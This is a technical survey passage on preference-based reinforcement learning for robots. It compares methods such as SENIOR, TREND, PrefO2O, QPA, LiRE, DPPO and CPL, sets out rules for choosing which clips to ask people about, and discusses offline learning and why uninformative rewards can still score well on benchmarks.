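The reliable answers then train both the reward model and a small addition to the image model. This system, ROVED, matched or beat PEBBLE on Meta-World tasks while using 50% to 80% fewer reliable answers. When Ghosh and colleagues reused the adapted image model on related tasks, the total reduction rose to between 75% and 90%.

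ROVED also learns from the robot's dynamics, or how its actions change its surroundings. The addition to the image model is trained to predict which action the robot took from images taken before and after a step. The program records every action, so this training needs no labeller. It encourages the image model to represent things the robot can affect, such as the position of the gripper, which matter more for judging a clip than the colour of the table.

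A further group of methods changes how the robot explores after the first answers have arrived. RUNE (2022) adds a bonus for states on which the reward networks disagree. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, object that such states may have nothing to do with the task. Their bonus depends on the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{preference}}(p)}{f_{\text{explored}}(p)}$$

where $p$ is the position of the robot's hand, the top line is how densely that position occurs in the preference data, and the bottom line is how densely it occurs in the robot's experience. If the densities are 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3. If they are 0.1 and 0.5, it is 0.2. The program rescales the ratio to between 0 and 1, adds a small multiple of it to the learned reward, and shrinks that multiple over time. When the task was to lock a door, the hand was concentrating on the area around the lock after 200,000 steps,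 while with RUNE's bonus it showed no clear interest in the lock. SENIOR also chooses clips in which the robot clearly moves, and pairs those that move in different directions.

Ni and colleagues compared these ideas on six Meta-World tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs per task. The budget was 250 answers on four tasks and 1,000 on the two harder ones, opening and unlocking a door. The table shows the average success rate after a million steps. MRN (2022) adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic trained on it predicts the labellers' choices, and QPA (2023) uses questions about recent behaviour.

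| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% |
| QPA | 53% |
| MRN | 54% |
| RUNE | 60% |
| RUNE and MRN | 70% |
| SENIOR and PEBBLE | 86% |
| SENIOR and MRN | 97% |

Adding either SENIOR's bonus or its method of choosing clips to MRN improved results, and adding both worked best. Ni and colleagues tried three rates of shrinking the bonus and reported the best one, which gives SENIOR some advantage over methods with nothing similar to tune. That advantage is unlikely to explain SENIOR's lead of 27 percentage points over the next-best method.

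These budgets are much smaller than the thousands of answers that PEBBLE used in 2021, but the clips are longer. On Meta-World, Lee and colleagues showed 10 steps per clip, and Ni and colleagues showed 50. Each comparison shows two clips, so 2,500 of the older comparisons cover 50,000 steps and 250 of the newer ones cover 25,000. The number of answers fell by a factor of ten, but the amount of behaviour to watch fell only by half. The time a person needs to give the answers would fall by somewhere between these two amounts.

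### Starting from what the robot already has

The robot can also start with a reward from another source instead of exploring at random. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses the comparisons to learn a correction to such a reward, such as one inferred from 50 demonstrations.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase with one to three demonstrations, which the policy first imitates and which then remain part of the training data. Its main purpose is to cope with wrong answers. Each of its three reward networks selects the 60% of answers in a batch that best fit its own predictions, and the next network trains on them. A network that has memorised a wrong answer therefore can't select that answer for its own training. With 40% of the scripted answers deliberately reversed, TREND's success rates on three Meta-World tasks were 40 to 70 percentage points higher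 than those of other methods given the same demonstrations. Its highest success rates were about 90%.

A robot may be able to learn a new task without any human labels for it, if people have already labelled similar tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 human labels on each of two or three source tasks, such as closing a window or pressing a button. Its program represents each pair of clips by the difference between them, in a form it can compare across tasks. When the robot practises a new task, the program matches new pairs with old ones and labels the new pairs by a weighted vote of the old labels.

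Suppose 70% of the match for a new pair is with old pairs in which people preferred the first clip, 20% with pairs in which they preferred the second, and 10% with ties. The program labels the first clip as better, with a confidence of 0.7. It then multiplies that confidence by a measure of how much the new pair resembles anything in the source tasks. For a pair that is as easy to represent as the average source pair, this measure is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so the label's final weight is 0.26. The robot also starts with the reward model from the source tasks instead of an untrained one.

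Wang and colleagues tested this on seven arm tasks and the Walker. PrefO2O matched or beat both soft actor-critic trained on the true reward and a version of PEBBLE that got scripted answers about the new task. It could do better than methods with perfect information because those methods had to learn from scratch. Without the transferred reward model, PrefO2O learned more slowly at first but caught up on several tasks. When the source tasks used a different robot arm, the success rate fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

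The source answers mostly reflected how directly and how far the hand moved towards the object. This information helps with almost any task in these benchmarks, so they are probably a favourable test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet handle a new task that depends on something absent from all the source tasks, for example how gently to hold an egg when the robot has only learned to reach quickly for a window handle.

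### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

| Method | Tasks | Answers about the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENIOR, by Ni and colleagues | Six Meta-World tasks | 250 or 1,000, scripted | 97% success, against 53% for PEBBLE |
| TREND, by Huang and colleagues | Three Meta-World tasks | Scripted, up to 40% wrong, plus 1 to 3 demonstrations | Up to 90% success |
| ROVED, by Ghosh and colleagues | Meta-World tasks | 50% to 80% fewer than PEBBLE | Equal to PEBBLE or better |
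| R4, by Kharyal and colleagues | Locomotion in OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite | Ratings in place of comparisons | Equal to comparison methods or better |
| PrefO2O, by Wang and colleagues | Seven arm tasks and the Walker | None, after 100 human answers per source task | Equal to training on the true reward or better |

No method leads overall, because each team compared its own method with older ones, using different tasks and budgets. For an arm task with a few hundred reliable comparisons and no other help, SENIOR has the strongest result. PrefO2O needs the least new labelling if someone has already collected answers on related tasks, and TREND is the obvious candidate if many answers are wrong and a person can demonstrate the task once or twice. SENIOR, TREND, ROVED and PrefO2O all build on PEBBLE, so in principle researchers could combine them. Better exploration is compatible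 with labels that take less human effort, but the gains may overlap, since a robot that starts with a good reward model has less need of an exploration bonus to find the door handle.

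## Selecting which clips to compare

Picking pairs of clips at random wastes many questions. Early in training, most pairs show two similar failures, and the person's answer is nearly random. In other pairs, one clip is better in every way, and the program could have predicted the answer. In the driving example, the three candidate weight vectors for speed and distance were (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Suppose they are equally likely, and clip A is both faster and further from the other car, with a feature difference of (2, 2). The probability that the person picks A is then 0.88, 0.94 and 0.88 under the three candidates. The person will probably pick A, which will leave the candidates almost equally likely.

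To choose better questions, the program has to estimate how useful an answer would be before asking. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so most methods look only for the best next question.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their driving questions by volume removal. When the program updates the candidates' probabilities after an answer, their total drops below 1 before rescaling, and the missing part is the volume removed. Let $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ be the average probabilities that the candidates give to the two answers. Answer A then removes $1 - \bar p_A$, which equals $\bar p_B$, and answer B removes $\bar p_A$. The expected removal is

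$$V = \bar p_A \bar p_B + \bar p_B \bar p_A = 2\,\bar p_A \bar p_B$$

It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the program assigns both answers equal probability. But two identical clips also produce an even split, and the answer carries no information. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that no question scores higher than such a pair. In practice, the search usually stops at some other pair, but that pair may still be very hard to judge. If someone's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal leads the robot to ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1.

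### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by expected information gain instead:

$$I = H(\bar p_A) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(p_A(w))\right], \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_A(w)$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ answers A, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's weights were known, because people don't always answer consistently.

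For a feature difference of (2, −1), the three candidates give probabilities of 0.88, 0.60 and 0.27 that A is preferred. The average probability is 0.58, which has an entropy of 0.98 bits. The entropies of the three separate probabilities are 0.53, 0.97 and 0.84 bits, which average 0.78. The difference, about 0.20 bits, is the information the answer is expected to provide, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely candidates.

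| Clip A compared with clip B | Feature difference | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Faster and further away | (2, 2) | 0.18 | 0.01 bits |
| Faster but closer | (2, −1) | 0.49 | 0.20 bits |
| Much faster but much closer | (4, −4) | 0.49 | 0.60 bits |

Volume removal ranks the pair of identical clips first and gives the last two pairs nearly the same score. Information gain is three times as high for the pair with the stronger contrast, because most candidate reward functions then predict an answer confidently but disagree on which answer.

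Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those answers. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

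Information gain can also help decide when to stop asking questions. If the designer can assign each question a penalty in bits, the program should stop once no available question is expected to provide more information than its penalty.

The accuracy of the information gain calculation depends on its model of how people answer. Merker and colleagues changed that model for their coffee-carrying robot by giving each feature a separate number for how strongly it influences a particular answer. The program sets these numbers high for features that the demonstrations neglected, so information gain tends to be higher for pairs that differ on those features. If people attend to something else, the program will misinterpret their answers.

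### Rules for neural reward models

A neural reward model has too many parameters for a program to track the probability of every setting. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble as a substitute. If a share $p$ of the networks predicts that the person will choose clip A, the variance of their votes is

$$p(1-p)$$

The variance of the networks' votes on a pair of clips is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. With three networks, the variance can only be 0 or 0.22, so many pairs tie. Programs can avoid these ties by using the variance of the networks' predicted probabilities instead.

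A rule that needs less computation uses one network and picks the pairs whose predicted answer has the highest entropy. This rule has the same weakness as volume removal, because a network that gives both clips the same score predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred.

Coverage ignores the predictions and tries to represent the whole range of recorded behaviour. The program describes each pair by a list $x$ of all the states in both clips. From a pool $G$ of pairs, it looks for a set $C$ of a given size that minimises

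$$\max_{x \in G}\; \min_{c \in C}\; \lVert x - c \rVert$$

This is the distance from the worst-represented pair in the pool to the nearest chosen one.

Ni and colleagues paired clips that move in different directions because they expected people to find them easier to compare. Their system, SENIOR, finds the main direction of movement in each clip ($v^0$ and $v^1$) and picks pairs for which $v^0 \cdot v^1$ is low. Their experiments in simulation can't show whether people find these pairs easier to compare, because difficulty didn't affect the scripted teacher's answers.

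Statisticians treat the choice of questions as a problem in experimental design. For a linear reward, each question adds $P(1-P)\,\psi\psi^\top$ to the Fisher information matrix, where $P$ is the predicted probability of answer A and $\psi$ is the difference between the two clips' features. The larger this matrix, the more precisely the answers determine the reward's weights. Identical clips add nothing because $\psi$ is zero. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used experimental design to choose among pairs of trajectories and proved limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that researchers have not fully studied how accurate such approximations are for deep networks. It also describes methods that choose labellers by their reliability.

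### Asking several questions at once

Programs often choose pairs of clips in batches, because choosing one pair at a time makes people wait while the program updates its estimates and searches for the next pair. Choosing one at a time also prevents several people from answering at once.

The ten highest-scoring questions make a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical, and the first answer would make most of the others unnecessary. Bıyık and Sadigh used successive elimination to avoid this. From 500,000 random pairs, their program kept the 200 that scored highest. It then repeatedly found the two most similar questions and removed the less informative one, until ten remained.

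Bıyık and colleagues later got better results from a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. For a set of two questions, the standard form is

$$P(\{1, 2\}) \propto q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ measure how informative each question is, and $s$ measures their similarity from 0 to 1. At $s = 0.9$, the last factor is 0.19, so the program is unlikely to choose both questions unless they are exceptionally informative. Larger batches save more waiting time but need more answers in total, because the program chooses each question without knowing the answers to the others in its batch.

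### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

Different reward weights can lead to the same behavior. On an empty road, a car with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0.6, 0.8) both drive fast. If the car will only use empty roads, a question that distinguishes these weights won't improve its driving, but it still scores as useful under information gain.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences matter. A function $f$ measures how closely two rewards agree, for example in how they rank a set of trajectories. The program then chooses the question $Q$ that maximises

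$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{w, w' \mid Q, q}\left[f(R_w, R_{w'})\right]$$

For each possible answer $q$, the inner average covers pairs of weight vectors drawn from the updated probabilities. A good question leaves candidates that imply the same behaviour, even if their weights differ. The trajectories used to calculate $f$ can come from the place where the robot will work, while people judge clips from a simulator.

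An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues shows people the best trajectories under two plausible rewards, choosing rewards for which mistaking one for the other would lead to poor behavior. It must find the best trajectory for every candidate reward, whereas the newer method by Ellis and colleagues only has to compare rewards. Ellis and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, and report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

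### Tests against random questions

Experiments have given mixed results on how much these rules help when the reward model is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith et al., 2021) compared the rules using PEBBLE on the Quadruped, with ten runs per rule. Ensemble disagreement and entropy gave the best policies. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With a scripted teacher that declared a tie when two clips had similar totals, disagreement and entropy led to more ties than the other rules but still gave higher returns. Ties still give the reward model information, but a person may find judging so many close pairs tiring.

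Lee and colleagues also varied how they spread the questions across sessions. They compared a constant number per session with two other schedules, one that started with twice as many and decreased, and one that started with half as many and increased. With the same total number of answers, neither changing schedule helped much on most tasks.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, chose clips to compare from a fixed set of recordings. The table shows their results on the five tasks where a good reward mattered most. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy, and 100 to training on the true reward.

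| Task | Random | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (Maze2D-Umaze) | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Half-Cheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic (Flow-Merge) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues' results show disagreement beating random questions on four of the five tasks, although they conclude that it did so on all five. Each number averages only three runs, and the kitchen results depend heavily on the kind of average used. An average that gives less weight to extreme runs puts disagreement at 138.5 and information gain at 102.8.

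The algorithm used to train the policy also affects how the selection methods compare. When the researchers used a different offline algorithm in the small maze, the policy scored 87.0 with random questions and 54.8 with questions chosen by disagreement. A reward model that predicts people's choices more accurately can also produce a worse policy. On Flow-Merge, the reward model trained on questions chosen by disagreement predicted 88% of unseen choices correctly, against 84% for the one trained on random questions, but it led to a worse policy.

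### Asking about what the robot does now

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation for this. PEBBLE can select clips of stored behaviour that the policy gave up long ago. Suppose a robot arm has learned to reach a block and now needs to learn how to grip it. The reward networks' predictions may differ most on clips in which the arm waves around far from the block. Answers about those clips improve the reward model's predictions for places the arm no longer visits, but not for gripping.

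Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a task where a point moves across a square towards a goal. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement mostly lay outside the region the current policy visited. Their method, QPA, picks clips at random from only the ten most recent trajectories. It also takes half of the policy's training data from those trajectories, so the policy trains more on situations that people have just judged.

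With scripted answers, QPA beat PEBBLE and SURF on six locomotion tasks, even though it used a single reward network and the other two used ensembles to choose questions by disagreement. QPA performed worse when it drew 20% or 50% of its questions from the whole memory. Asking about recent behaviour helped by itself, but the full gain also required the change to the training data. On-policy methods avoid most of this problem because they collect new trajectories for every update.

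The advantage was less consistent in the Meta-World comparison by Ni and colleagues, where QPA and PEBBLE tied on average. QPA succeeded far more often at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but far less often at closing a window (26% against 60%). This may be because a policy stuck in a poor routine generates only clips of that routine, so people never compare it with something better the robot did earlier.

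### A comparison with human answers

All the comparisons of neural reward models above used scripted teachers, but Shin and colleagues also ran a test with six people, who each answered 100 random questions about the medium maze. The ensemble couldn't retrain quickly enough between answers to choose questions live, so the program selected 15 of each person's answers afterwards.

Policies trained on 15 randomly selected answers averaged 119.8 points, and those trained on 15 selected by disagreement averaged 117.3. Training on the true reward gave 134.6. Random selection did better for four of the six people. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers and again selected 15, the scores were 122.5 for random selection and 122.6 for disagreement. They suggest that selecting by disagreement needs a larger pool to show an advantage, since 100 random questions include few exceptional ones.

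## Learning from a fixed dataset without new trials

A robot that practises during training can damage itself or its surroundings, and an accurate simulator may not exist. Offline preference learning avoids new trials by using recordings that somebody has already made, perhaps for a different task. Shin and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The program cuts short clips from the recordings and pairs them, at random or by how much its reward networks disagree.
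2. A person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. The program fits a reward model to the answers.
4. The reward model scores every recorded step, including all those the person never saw.
5. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the recordings and their new rewards.

In the small maze, the program received answers about five random pairs and then ten more, one at a time. These fifteen answers determined the rewards for a million recorded steps.

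For the last step they mostly used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \exp\left(\frac{G(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the usual return from that state, and the designer chooses $\beta$. The policy learns to copy recorded actions, and the reward determines how strongly it copies each one. With $\beta = 1$, an action gets a weight of 2.7 if its return was one point higher than usual and 0.37 if it was one point lower.

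### Behaviour that no recording contains

The recordings don't have to show the desired task. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a simulated point moving between random places in an open area. No recording contained a full circuit. One of the researchers compared clips, preferring anticlockwise movement, and the resulting policy circled the area indefinitely. The learned reward could favour moving left along the top and down the left side, for example, and the policy could join these movements from different recordings. Six other people later taught almost the same orbit. From the same recordings, the researchers also taught the point to trace a Z and a digital 2. In a maze, a policy trained with 25 comparisons took a longer route to the goal that avoided a forbidden region.

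They also recorded 1,000 episodes of a cart moving at random with a pole attached. The table shows how many steps of a 200-step episode matched each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Random recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The policy balanced the pole for only a little over half of each episode, but that is nearly five times as long as in the data.

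### Good scores from useless rewards

Before testing their method on D4RL, Shin and colleagues checked whether its tasks needed a good reward. They replaced every reward in each dataset with the dataset's average or with zero, so the rewards carried no information about which actions were good. They trained policies with AWR and scored them on the true reward, averaging three runs. In D4RL's dataset names, "random", "medium" and "expert" describe the policy that produced the recordings.

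| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah-random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On Hopper-medium, the policy trained with the constant reward did slightly better than the one trained with the true reward. In the maze, where the recorded trips go to many different places, training with either replacement produced a policy worse than a random one. Shin and colleagues compared ways of selecting questions only on the tasks where useless rewards caused a substantial drop in performance, which were five of the 17.

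The formula for AWR explains much of this. If every reward is zero, $G$ and $V$ are zero, every action gets a weight of 1, and the policy copies the recordings. A constant reward has the same effect if all episodes are equally long. The Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a positive constant reward favours staying upright.

However, these Hopper policies were poor, since even 1,152 points is little more than a Hopper earns by standing still. AWR may have learned poorly from any reward, so the test needed to be repeated with stronger algorithms.

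### Why a wrong reward can work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The table shows some results for implicit Q-learning (IQL), which most studies of offline preference learning use, and ATAC, which is designed to be more pessimistic about actions outside the data. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance. "Medium-replay" data was collected throughout a policy's training until it reached a medium level of performance, and "medium-expert" data mixes recordings of medium and expert policies.

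| Dataset | Algorithm | True | Zero | Random | Reversed | Copying the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper-medium | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Walker-medium-expert | IQL | 111.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 103.0 |
| Half-Cheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

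On Hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. With the wrong rewards, it also scored far higher than a policy that copied the data, so copying can't fully explain these results.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of pessimistic algorithms and favourable data. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about whatever follows an unfamiliar action. Maximising a reward $\tilde r$ then amounts to solving

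$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{while staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

Sufficiently pessimistic algorithms provably solve this problem approximately. If every policy that stays within the data is good at the real task, training on almost any reward $\tilde r$ will produce a good policy.

One illustration uses a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the agent reached the key and stayed there. In the other 400, it touched the lava and the recording stopped. A policy that copied the most common actions walked into the lava. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key whether it was trained with the true rewards, zero rewards, random rewards or reversed rewards. This happened because it gave the worst possible value to whatever followed an early end, and only the successful episodes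 ran to full length.

Recordings of the Hopper have a similar bias, because falls cut episodes short and longer episodes usually have higher returns. The reversed reward would encourage a robot learning by trial and error to fall over or run backwards. The offline learner avoids both if neither appears in the data. Half-Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well the robot ran. On the Half-Cheetah medium-expert data, which includes both good and mediocre running, ATAC's score fell by about half when the reward was wrong.

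Li and colleagues tuned up to two settings per algorithm separately for each wrong reward, using scores on the true task, so some information about the true reward reached the policies trained on wrong rewards. For training on wrong rewards, they also removed the steps in which the Hopper or Walker fell. Removing these steps made little difference to ATAC on Hopper-medium, but on Hopper-medium-replay it cut IQL's score with the true reward from 61.0 to 6.1. IQL's low scores with wrong rewards on that dataset, between 1.5 and 16.5, therefore don't show that it needed a better reward.

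A high score on a dataset like Hopper-medium is weak evidence that the learned reward is good, because training with an uninformative reward can produce the same score. Differences in score between reward models can still be informative. On one Hopper dataset, the Preference Transformer far outscored the standard network with the same recordings and offline algorithm, so the reward clearly mattered there.

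Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a measure of how much a dataset helps:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\min}}$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible score and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores. With $J^* = 100$, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.7 for Half-Cheetah-medium-expert. Favourable data can be useful outside a benchmark, for example when unsafe actions never appear in the recordings. But data can also be biased against what the user wants, and then even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

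### Harder datasets and ranked lists

Because of these findings, Choi, Jung and colleagues built new datasets for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They recorded everything that soft actor-critic did while learning tasks in Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, so the recordings include many failures. They made a second collection from expert policies with added noise. Li and colleagues note that episodes in the original Meta-World all last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, so episode length does not reveal whether it succeeded.

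LiRE gets more information from each answer by ranking clips in a list. To place a new clip, a person compares it with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the upper or lower half, and so on. Placing a clip in a list of seven takes at most three answers. Clips judged equal share a place. Once the list is complete, the program can derive an answer for every pair in it.

By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers. On average, it used 500 answers to rank about 240 clips and produce about 5,700 pairs. Asking about separate pairs would have covered 1,000 clips but produced only 500 pairs. The ranking also shows that the best and worst of three clips differ more than neighbouring clips do, which can't be learned from separate pairs.

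LiRE also changes the formula for choices. Instead of taking the exponential of a clip's total reward, it keeps rewards positive and uses the total itself as the clip's strength:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\sum_t \hat r^1_t}{\sum_t \hat r^1_t + \sum_t \hat r^2_t}$$

If two clips have total rewards of 20 and 10, the better clip has a 0.67 probability of being preferred, the same as with totals of 40 and 20. The same consistency in people's answers therefore implies a larger difference in reward between two good clips than between two bad ones, which helps separate good behaviour from the best.

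The table shows average success on eight Meta-World tasks, with 500 answers from a scripted teacher and IQL as the offline algorithm. SeqRank is an earlier method that builds much shorter lists.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| True reward | 86% |
| Standard network | 40% |
| Preference Transformer | 41% |
| Standard networks, questions chosen by disagreement | 43% |
| SeqRank | 50% |
| LiRE | 75% |

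The standard network's low average shows that a poor reward usually led to a poor policy on these recordings, although the network reached 98% at opening a drawer. The Preference Transformer's 21-point lead on locomotion nearly disappeared here. D4RL may have exaggerated that lead, but the tasks also differ, and the labels now came from a program instead of the researchers.

Both of LiRE's changes contributed. On a box-closing task, the new formula alone raised the success rate from 10% to 11% and the lists alone raised it to 23%, while together they raised it to 52%. On a lever-pulling task, the formula alone raised the success rate from 51% to 70%, and adding lists raised it to 96%. The lists also helped when the scripted teacher made mistakes. But they depend on fine distinctions, and LiRE lost its advantage over separate pairs on a button-pressing task when the teacher judged many more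 pairs equal.

### Training the policy directly on choices

A reward model is only a means of training a policy, so several methods leave it out. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, measured how far a policy $\pi$ is from a clip $\sigma$ by comparing its actions with the recorded ones:

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert$$

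Their method, DPPO, trains the policy to be closer to the preferred clip $\sigma^+$ than to the rejected clip $\sigma^-$, by maximising

$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi, \sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi, \sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi, \sigma^-)}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score depends only on the difference between the two distances. A policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 scores −0.51, and so does one at 1.2 and 1.6, although the second has drifted far from both clips. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores become −0.64 and −0.91, so the second policy is penalised for drifting.

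A few hundred human answers cover little of the data, so DPPO first trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would choose. The network then labels more pairs, but it never scores individual steps. Because its predictions differed widely for almost identical clips, An and colleagues also trained it to predict that a person would be equally likely to choose either of two clips that overlap almost completely.

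They used between 100 and 500 human answers per task. The table compares average scores.

| Tasks | True reward, with IQL | Preference Transformer, with IQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah | 82.7 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen robot | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

An and colleagues suggest that DPPO outperformed training on the true reward on the robotic hand because learning accurate values is hard with 24 joints. The data may also have helped, because the recordings came from or were inspired by human demonstrations, and DPPO stays close to recorded actions. An and colleagues left out AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer had done well, because of a serious bug in the environment's code.

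Inverse preference learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh introduced in 2023, keeps the critic but drops the separate reward network. The critic's value for an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging this gives

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

If an action is worth 5.0, the next state is worth 4.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is $5.0 - 0.99 \times 4.5 = 0.545$. The program substitutes the implied reward for $\hat r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the critic on people's choices. The policy then learns from the critic.

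Contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues, needs no critic either. It assumes that people choose by regret, so a clip's score is the sum of its actions' advantages. If the algorithm also adds a bonus for varied behaviour with weight $\alpha$, the best policy satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

An action's advantage can therefore be read off from how readily the best policy would take it. Ignoring discounting, substituting this into the regret model gives

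$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \alpha \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \alpha \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \alpha \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the policy assigns probability densities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two actions in the first clip, and 0.2 and 0.5 to the two in the second. The products are 0.20 and 0.10, so the formula gives a probability of 0.67 that a person will choose the first clip. Fitting these predicted probabilities to people's answers trains the policy directly, without a reinforcement learning step.

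DPPO and IPL did worse than a standard reward network on the datasets that Choi and colleagues built. With 500 answers, DPPO averaged 15% success and IPL 24%, against 40% for the reward network. Doubling the answers raised DPPO only to 16% and IPL to 30%. DPPO's good results on D4RL may therefore depend on recordings that are already worth copying. The labels may also explain the difference, because An and colleagues used human labels instead of scripted ones.

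### Weighting whole clips

People judge whole clips, but most offline algorithms use a reward for each step. Three steps with scores of 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as three with scores of 5, −1 and −1, so choices between clips may not show which step deserves the credit. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring steps separately when training the policy.

Their program fits an advantage function $A$ to people's choices, using the regret model, and adds up its values over a clip $\tau$. It then looks for a distribution over clips that has the highest average advantage without moving too far from the recorded distribution $p_D$. The solution is

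$$p^*(\tau) \propto p_D(\tau)\, e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

The policy can't produce this distribution exactly, so the program fits it as closely as possible, which means maximising

$$\sum_\tau e^{A(\tau)/\lambda} \sum_{(s_t, a_t) \in \tau} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This resembles AWR, but every action in a clip gets the same weight. For clips with total advantages of 3 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ weights the better clip 7.4 times as heavily as the other, while $\lambda = 10$ weights it only 1.2 times as heavily. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy learns from a handful of clips, and if it is too large, the policy copies good and bad clips almost equally. PAWS sets $\lambda$ automatically by aiming for a certain effective number of clips.

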